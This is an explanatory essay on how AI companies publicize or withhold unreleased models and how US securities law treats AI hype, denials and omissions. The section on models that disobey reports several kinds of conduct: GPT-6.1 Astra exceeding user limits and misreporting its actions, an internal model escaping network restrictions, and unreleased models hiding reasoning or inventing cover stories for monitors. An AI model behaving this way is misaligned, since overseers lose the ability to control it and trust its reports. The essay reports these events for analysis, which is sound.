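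In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that the demonstration had been too easy because Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't expose the rest of the computer. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified tests, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

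The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, also saw steady progress rather than a leap. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement looks larger in terms of failures, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. But Newport's more basic complaint was that outsiders couldn't judge the model properly because Anthropic had kept it private.

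The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, went further and said that many smaller models were just as capable. The security company AISLE had some evidence for this. It gave small models pieces of code containing flaws that Mythos had found, and they recognized several of the flaws. However, the models didn't have to search a whole operating system for the right piece, which is much of the work. Without a count of false alarms, it is also hard to tell whether they can distinguish flawed code from safe code or would flag both. AISLE also had a commercial interest, since its product doesn't depend on having the most powerful model.

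Anthropic had given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Mythos, so the claims did not rest on Anthropic's word alone. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* included "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025.

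AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete them all, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version AISI tested in May completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

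These results cast doubt on Schneier's claim. Opus 4.6, one of the best models on the market a few weeks earlier, couldn't finish The Last Ones, so it is unlikely that many small models could. But AISI agreed with part of Marcus's first objection. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

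Mythos also didn't stay exceptional for long. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports AISI's finding that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. The newer Mythos beat GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public. The test scores don't show whether OpenAI was less careful or Anthropic was more worried than it needed to be.

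### Mathematics from models nobody can buy

OpenAI regularly announces what its unreleased models can do in mathematics. In July 2025 it claimed that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* noted at the time that the company gave few details and that the result needed independent checking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about points in a plane.

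In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, about a month before customers got the finished model. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Ten results would be much more impressive from ten attempts than from a thousand.

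In September, OpenAI said that another unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but didn't say which ones. Some mathematicians complained that they couldn't verify claims without published proofs, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians, which OpenAI had set up that month, urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid marketing exercises.

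OpenAI followed much of it on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which works out to roughly one family for every 11 problems. It did not name the model or publish its prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working towards releasing the model but gave no date.

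A proof is a particularly good way to advertise a hidden model. Mathematicians can check it without using the model, and many of OpenAI's proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. This avoids Newport's complaint about Mythos. As with o1, competitors learn what is possible but not how to do it.

Anthropic has done something similar, though in a much odder way. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude. On 20 November, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* noted that Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before.

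Alpöge's claim that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis would have been peculiar marketing. He posted four pages on his personal website, with no announcement on social media, and Anthropic made no public comment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he wrote that he had messaged "Dario" about announcing the result and that "there was a constraint to respect". He didn't say what the constraint was, though it may have been related to the share sale. He also called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical reading of it. The shares fell by more than 9% that day. He posted a Lean proof, but reviewers still had to confirm that its more than 175,000 files prove the actual hypothesis and don't rely on an extra assumption.

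### Models that disobey

OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was less flattering than Anthropic's for restricting Mythos. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

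A bank might be impressed that a model can find flaws in any browser, but it won't be eager to give its accounts to one that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI revealed that it had a more capable model, but it also gave up a launch planned for October, which was expensive if GPT-6.1 would have sold better than the disappointing GPT-6.2.

Accidents can also reveal hidden models. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. To explain the incident, OpenAI had to admit that it had another unreleased model.

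On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Competitors would normally have had to guess these figures. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development that use such a measure, but he admitted that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

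The measure is log-perplexity, and better models score lower. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and models began consistently solving open mathematics problems at around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores mean that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47%. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph also includes OpenAI's next internal model, some way ahead of GPT-6.2.

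OpenAI gave outsiders a number for a model it hadn't released while it was also looking for investors. The number covers only pretraining, and companies' data and methods differ too much for easy comparison. Competitors can still learn more from it than from a vague remark that the next model is a big step up.

Two days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. More than two dozen sources said the models were very hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

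### Is a warning an advertisement?

David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. Compulsory safety testing might cost a company with billions in revenue very little but put a start-up out of business. Restrictions on downloadable models would also remove a cheap alternative to Claude. LeCun made the point about downloadable models in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. He told a worried US senator that he was "being played". LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which gave many of its models away, so he too had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic rejects Sacks's description.

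This criticism can hold even if everything Anthropic says is true, because a company can choose the true statements that help it and make them when investors are listening. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and called for an industry-wide pause. It had filed its confidential IPO papers the week before, and some observers suspected that it was trying to generate interest, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. The pause would apply only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to it, so the call committed Anthropic to very little.

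The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that withholding Mythos, at least, was a real sacrifice, because selling it would probably have pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *Against Credulous AI Hype* that the model might not have been ready. If so, Anthropic gave up no revenue by withholding it.

Wiblin's figure looks much too high in hindsight. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, on general sale in June, and the company's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. Even a real sacrifice would not settle the question, because a thoroughly cynical company might have made it too. If selling Mythos to everyone would have added $20 billion a year in revenue, waiting the 63 days from its announcement to Fable's release cost about $3.5 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation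 of the November offering, a 1% higher share price is worth $15 billion to shareholders.

The warnings have also done the companies some damage. Mythos's reputation probably contributed to the June export controls. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar called for Congress to hear from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before trading opened that day, though there is no evidence that the report caused the drop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a congresswoman's call to ban superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 20-year prison terms for people who develop it.

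Senators have proposed imprisoning AI suppliers, an outcome that a marketing campaign is unlikely to have aimed for. But the companies' warnings didn't cause all of the political reaction. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which would have alarmed politicians whatever anyone had said about Mythos.

The best evidence of sincerity would be what people at the company told one another before they had an audience. Mills's sources provide some evidence of this kind, since many of them were more worried than their own executives seemed to be. Their accounts make it hard to believe that the publicity department invented the fear, but they don't show why executives choose to publicize it on a particular day.

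Warnings that make a company look bad are also useful evidence. In its documents on Mythos, Anthropic admitted a training mistake that could have taught the model to disguise its reasoning, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. A company that only wanted to advertise would have left that out. It would also prefer to keep independent testers away from a weak product, but Anthropic let AISI test Mythos and publish the model's failures. Such a company would also have little reason to delay training a model that nobody had heard of, yet Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had done so to improve security. If documents confirmed that delay, it would be better evidence than any essay.

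None of this rules out salesmanship, since Anthropic's researchers can be frightened by test results while its sales staff are delighted with the coverage. The evidence indicates that Mythos is a real advance, that withholding it was a reasonable precaution, and that the publicity made the danger sound more immediate than AISI's tests could establish.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but critics accuse the company of hiding its computers. In its December 2024 paper on the V3 model, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it valued at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. American companies were spending far more, and many news reports treated the figure as the whole cost of DeepSeek's AI. Alarmed investors wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value on 27 January 2025.

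The paper itself said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. For the final training run, the number is believable. Researchers estimate the calculations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters active for each piece of text, times the number of pieces:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Dividing the total number of calculations in pretraining by the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for it gives about 340 trillion calculations a second for each chip. That is around 35% of the H800's advertised top speed at ordinary training precision, and a competent team can achieve that share.

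The disagreement about DeepSeek's total hardware is harder to resolve. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said without offering evidence that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful chip that US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but thought many were weaker versions that Nvidia had been allowed to export. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

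In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the ban, while Nvidia said its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek acknowledged in material accompanying a paper in *Nature* that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work. So it had more hardware than the V3 paper described, and developing its models certainly cost far more than $5.6 million. No public evidence proves that it also had smuggled chips. If it did, it had both legal and competitive reasons to keep quiet about them.

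DeepSeek's figure worked as both a boast and an understatement, because it made the engineers look brilliant and the company look poor. DeepSeek had published the necessary caveat, so people who repeated the figure without it deserve much of the blame for the confusion.

### The models nobody has heard of

The table includes only models that a company announced, admitted to later or let leak, so it misses any that a company has kept completely secret. Such secrecy can last for decades. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key encryption in 1973. American academics published the same method a few years later and became famous for it. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997, so a list of secret cryptographic breakthroughs compiled in 1990 would have missed it.

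The known cases probably understate how long companies keep models secret. Suppose companies hide ten models this year, and reveal five after six months and five after three years. Someone who counts them two years from now will find only the first five and conclude that companies keep models secret for six months. Advertised models are also easier to find than hidden ones, so we can't tell from the table whether companies advertise their unreleased models more often than they hide them.

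OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose when they had trained GPT-4 and the first Claude until around the time they released them. Mills reports that AI companies have discussed keeping their best models for internal use. If they start doing so, there may be no launch at which to mention those models.

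## When is an exaggerated claim to investors unlawful?

Investors can't test a model that a company hasn't released, so they depend partly on the law to keep the company honest about it. US securities law allows hype, such as calling an AI astonishing, but a company can face serious legal consequences for stating even one precise figure that its executives know is wrong.

### What an investor has to prove

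The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact, and half-truths, "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell. Because the rule covers "any security", it applies to OpenAI's private funding rounds as well as to Alphabet's listed shares.

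An investor who sues under the rule has to prove six things:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something material.
- The speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.
- The statement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities.
- The investor relied on it.
- The investor lost money.
- The falsehood caused the loss, rather than, say, a general fall in technology shares.

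Suppose a company announces that its AI answers all of a bank's customer complaints, when executives know that staff abroad answer most of them. An investor who buys shares at $50 has a strong case if the price drops to $35 after a newspaper reveals that staff do most of the work. She would probably lose if the executives had honestly believed an engineer's mistaken report, or if the price had fallen because interest rates rose.

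Reliance is easier to prove for listed shares. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has let courts presume that the price in an efficient market reflects what a company says publicly, and that anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on those statements. This makes it possible for thousands of shareholders to bring a class action. A venture capitalist who buys private shares usually has to show that she herself relied on the pitch deck.

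Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. Congress requires investors to set out, at the start of a case, specific facts that point strongly to it, before they can demand the company's internal emails. The SEC can demand documents during an investigation and doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. It can also use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales of shares and requires proof only of negligence. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate fraud.

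### Stricter liability for a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public takes on more legal risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and most don't have to prove that they read the statement. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company doesn't have that defense.

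Damages are based on how far the share price has fallen below the offer price. If a company sells a billion shares at $80 and they trade at $60 when buyers sue, it could owe up to $20 billion, less any part of the fall that it can prove had another cause. Anthropic's November offering was slightly larger than that. People who buy later on the stock exchange can also sue under Section 11, but only if they can trace their shares to the registered offering.

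Section 12(a)(2) also covers what executives say aloud to sell the shares, for instance at meetings with fund managers. A misled buyer can return the shares and recover the price with interest, unless the seller shows that it took reasonable care. Neither section covers private funding rounds.

In March 2026, a court dismissed the fraud claims in a suit against the software company C3.ai but allowed a narrow claim about its listing documents to proceed, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

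### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Judges dismiss many claims as puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. They also protect sincere opinions, within limits that the Supreme Court set in *Omnicare* in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

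In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can be unlawful if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false statement of fact. It can also mislead by omission, as when a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. An AI company would run the same risk if it said it believed its model was the safest on the market without comparing it with any others. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but federal appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 too.

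In 1995, Congress gave forecasts their own protection from private lawsuits. A company can defeat such a lawsuit if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A specific warning, such as "We may not be able to buy enough chips", protects it much better than "the future is uncertain". The company also wins if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, and proving recklessness is not enough.

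Courts also limit discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents, while they decide whether the protection applies. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls this a major advantage, because the cost of discovery is often the main reason companies settle.

The protection covers only companies that must already file regular reports with the SEC, as PolicyRisk's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* explains. The statute's text on GovInfo also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can therefore use the protection for their forecasts. Anthropic couldn't use it for forecasts connected with its November offering, but it can for later forecasts. OpenAI can't use it with private investors now and won't be able to for its own initial offering.

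In *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, the law professor Amanda Rose observes that companies going public don't publish their projections, which she finds unsurprising because the safe harbor excludes IPOs. OpenAI has given private investors a revenue forecast for 2027, but it has good reason to leave such a forecast out of a prospectus.

Companies without the statutory protection still have an older one that judges developed. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay them, but also warned at length that it might not. A private AI company that surrounds its forecasts with equally blunt warnings could make the same argument.

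### Four boasts an AI company might make

"We have the most capable model" is probably puffery. In August 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit against TELUS International, a technology services company whose chief executive had called it "better positioned than most" to benefit from AI. Mondaq's *Southern District Of New York Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Class Action* reports that the judge considered this an opinion and the phrase "premium provider" too general for investors to rely on. A California court took a similar view of a software company's claim that it was beating a competitor with "the most comprehensive platform", according to Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation*.

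The boundary isn't fixed, however. In September 2026 another New York judge considered a claim by the chief executive of UiPath, an automation company, that there was "no doubt there's better execution". The judge noted that investors had no objective benchmark for testing this, but called it a closer question and dismissed the suit because they hadn't shown scienter (Mondaq's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action*). An AI company could also be liable for such a claim if its executives had just seen a rival's model win every test, since they would be stating an opinion they didn't hold.

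"Our model solves 90% of this test" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the real score is 70%. It can also be a half-truth if the model usually scores 60% and reached 90% only on the best of 50 attempts, because an investor will probably assume that 90% is the normal result. The company can avoid the problem by saying how it ran the test. The company might also argue that nobody chooses shares based on that test, in which case the error may not be material.

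"We will have general intelligence within two years" is a forecast about something with no agreed definition. A listed company that accompanies it with good warnings is well protected from lawsuits. Even a private company would be difficult to sue, because the investor would have to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast, using evidence such as an internal forecast of ten years. But if the company adds that its current model already does the work of a senior researcher, that is a claim about the present, and the protection for forecasts doesn't cover it.

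"No human does this work" is the riskiest of the four claims if it is false, because its meaning is plain, it describes work already under way, and payroll records can disprove it. The SEC has brought cases over almost identical claims.

### The people behind the AI

Presto Automation sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that its product "eliminat[es] human order taking". In fact, the original version of Presto's own software turned speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. An improved version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed these workers for about 70% of orders. These findings come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

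Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by Presto's own workers abroad, so it could be accurate and still mislead nearly all readers. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that Presto was hiding from investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, which Presto called "our technology".

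The SEC relied on Section 17(a)(2), so it didn't have to prove intent. In January 2025 Presto agreed to an order to stop breaking the law, without admitting the findings. The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account, and The D&O Diary notes that the agency imposed no civil penalty. The blog also cites a commentator who thought this was probably the first SEC case over exaggerated AI claims against a company that filed regular public reports.

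Nate, a private start-up, offered an app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping website. The SEC sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025 under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by saying that AI made the purchases without human involvement. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that the authorities were willing to pursue such cases over private fundraising too.

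Prosecutors also charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. They allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed orders by hand. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to the automation figures and told employees they were a trade secret. An honest AI company might give the same reason for withholding figures from competitors, so investors can't tell from that reason alone whether the figures are good or bad.

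Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reported in June that the court had set a conference in the criminal case for 5 November. The law firm described the matter as the first AI-disclosure case heading for trial rather than settlement, which could help define how far liability extends.

The SEC's first cases over false AI claims, in March 2024, were smaller. Delphia, an investment adviser, said it used clients' data to help its AI pick investments, but it didn't have the AI it described. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2024). They had misled clients about a service, and the SEC charged them under the Investment Advisers Act instead of Rule 10b-5.

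The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In August the SEC accused GenesisAI, which ran a marketplace for AI models, of inventing a customer waitlist and misleading investors about revenue. The start-up had raised more than $5.3 million, and the company and its founder settled for just over $100,000, according to Perera's *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (2026). In September the SEC sued the people behind Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which look more like ordinary scams that used AI in their advertising. Cryptoaiml claimed its trading signals were 98% accurate but allegedly never made a trade, and TSAI Pro allegedly rented out trading bots that didn't exist.

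None of these companies trained frontier models. Most of the cases involved a claim about technology that supposedly already existed, which someone with access to the company could check. Quinn Emanuel finds the same pattern in older cases outside AI. For example, the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill, and later paid a $125 million penalty.

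Regulators prefer cases they can prove, so the absence of SEC cases about forecasts of artificial general intelligence is only weak evidence that every such forecast is lawful.

### Apple's promised Siri

Apple's shareholders have a harder case to prove, because it concerns features Apple said were coming. In June 2024 the company presented a much smarter version of its Siri voice assistant, which it said would arrive with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed the main improvements.

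South Korea's National Pension Service leads the shareholders' suit. Its law firm, KTMC, alleges in *Apple, Inc* that Apple barely had a working prototype and used video mock-ups of technology that didn't exist. In February 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 how long the work would take, and that fraud didn't cause the falls in its share price (CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*). The suit also covers Apple's statements about a court order on App Store payments, which makes it harder to tell which losses were due to Siri.

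Both sides in the Apple case have finished their written arguments on dismissal, and in November Legal 500 still listed the case as early-stage. The date Apple promised was a forecast, but investors could have taken the demonstration as evidence that the software already worked. If the judge lets the suit proceed on that basis, AI companies will have to be more careful about demonstrating unfinished products.

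Phone buyers have had more success with their separate suit over Siri. In July 2026 a judge approved a $250 million settlement that pays up to $95 per device, according to Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026).

Shareholders are suing over AI more often. Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500. Courts have dismissed many of the cases they have decided. One exception is the case against Evolv Technologies, whose investors said the company had exaggerated how well its AI detected weapons and had recorded revenue improperly. In April 2026, Evolv sought approval for a $15 million settlement.

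Shareholders have sued Microsoft, a frontier AI company, but their complaint is one of a group about hiding the cost of moving into AI rather than exaggerating what a model can do.

### Which exaggerations the law discourages

The fines in the AI cases would be negligible for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They were small partly because the companies were small, and Nikola's penalty shows that the SEC can seek much more. Across all securities class actions, the average settlement in the first half of 2026 was $56.4 million, or about 0.004% of Anthropic's value at its offering price, but a suit over a frontier company's shares could involve far larger losses. Executives also have personal reasons to be careful, since courts can bar them from running public companies or send them to prison.

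The chance of losing in court matters as much as the penalty. If a false claim brings a company an extra $1 billion and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $3 billion, lying is profitable only if the chance of losing is below one in three. The chance may well be higher than that for a false benchmark score, because customers can repeat the test when the model comes out and a departing engineer can reveal the original results. It is probably much lower for an insincere forecast of general intelligence, because investors would have to prove what the speaker believed.

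OpenAI's disputed run rate is more like the benchmark score, since anyone with access to the accounts can recalculate it. If OpenAI gave investors that figure while selling them shares, a court would ask whether OpenAI had explained how the method differed from its usual one. If the investors worked out the figure themselves, they would have trouble identifying a false statement by OpenAI. The vague promise about Claude-Next in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck carried much less legal risk.

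The law encourages AI companies to be vague. A lab that publishes an exact score and explains its method tells investors far more than one that predicts an intelligence revolution. But it also gives them more to sue over, so its lawyers may reasonably suggest deleting the score.

The SEC seems unlikely to change this soon. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, prefers to rely on the ordinary materiality standard instead of special disclosure rules for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Washing* (2026). Private investors could still win a case over a grand forecast if they found internal emails in which executives contradicted it, but they would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they could search for them.

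## May a company lawfully keep quiet about a lead, or deny it?

A US company may usually keep quiet about a technical lead, but it may not falsely deny having one. Rule 10b-5 covers statements that make a company look worse than it is as well as exaggerations. Even if a company says nothing false, it and its staff can break the law by buying its shares before the good news is public.

### Silence and half-truths

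In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." US law imposes no general duty on listed companies to announce important news as soon as it happens, though investors often assume it does. It requires disclosure on particular occasions, such as when a company files a regular report with the SEC or buys its own shares.

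The Supreme Court went further in 2024, in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure, which stored No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy, high-sulphur fuel. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency had adopted a sulphur limit that would stop most ships burning this fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss how the limit would affect its business. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

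An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie, arguing that an SEC rule called Item 303, which makes companies discuss known trends in their reports, had required it to warn shareholders. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking Item 303 does not by itself let investors sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. Investors must also show that omitting the information made something the company said misleading.

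According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, the Court defined a "pure omission" as saying nothing when the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. The justices compared it to a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents. Telling them only that he had dessert would be a half-truth, and investors can still sue over half-truths.

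Despite the ruling, the SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303, as Powell (2024) notes in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* adds that the justices contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11, the stricter law on registration statements, which does cover omitting required facts. However, Section 11 is little use against a company that hides good news in its prospectus, because the buyers paid too little for their shares and have no loss to recover.

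The justices also declined to explain when a half-truth becomes misleading, according to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*. It isn't always clear when a company has a duty to speak, either. The law professor Langevoort (2025) cites an earlier article in which he and a co-author called the case law on this point "muddled".

### How important does the fact have to be?

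A false statement or half-truth is securities fraud only if it concerns a material fact. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. This test is hard to apply to something that may never happen, such as a merger still under discussion or the release of a model that may fail its safety tests. Courts then weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company.

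Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and has found a training method with a 30% chance of producing a model that would add $100 billion to its value. The expected gain is $30 billion, or 6% of the company's value, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. If a company worth $4 trillion made the same discovery, the expected gain would be less than 1% of its value, and its lawyers could argue that the discovery was immaterial. Judges don't do this multiplication, and no fixed percentage determines whether a discovery is material.

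In *Basic*, the justices rejected the company's proposal for a simpler rule, under which merger talks would not be material until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. One argument for the rule was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. Blackmun, quoting a lower court, replied that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". An AI company would have similar trouble arguing that a model can't be material until managers decide to release it.

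Blackmun also separated the importance of a fact from the reasons for hiding it. A company's good reason for keeping a model secret from its rivals may justify saying nothing, but it doesn't make the model less important to investors, so it is no defence to a false statement.

### Shareholders who sold too cheaply

Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In September 1976 another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, began talking to Basic's executives about a merger. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. It also said that management knew of no "present or pending corporate development" that would explain heavy trading in its shares. On 19 December 1978 Basic's board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share.

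Shareholders who sold in the 14 months after the first denial sued, claiming the denials had kept the price down. The trial judge found that talks were under way at the time of the second and third denials but dismissed the case because the talks weren't certain to succeed. In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back without deciding whether Basic was liable.

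The investors in *Basic* sued over understatement, although the decision is best known for letting investors rely on the market price, which makes class actions over exaggeration possible. If an AI company denies having a better model, a shareholder who believes the denial and sells for too little has the same kind of claim as someone who overpays because of hype.

The company could defend itself by showing that the denial didn't affect the price, perhaps because analysts had already learned the truth. Blackmun found it odd that the shareholders had to argue both that the market used information efficiently and that three statements had misled it for 14 months.

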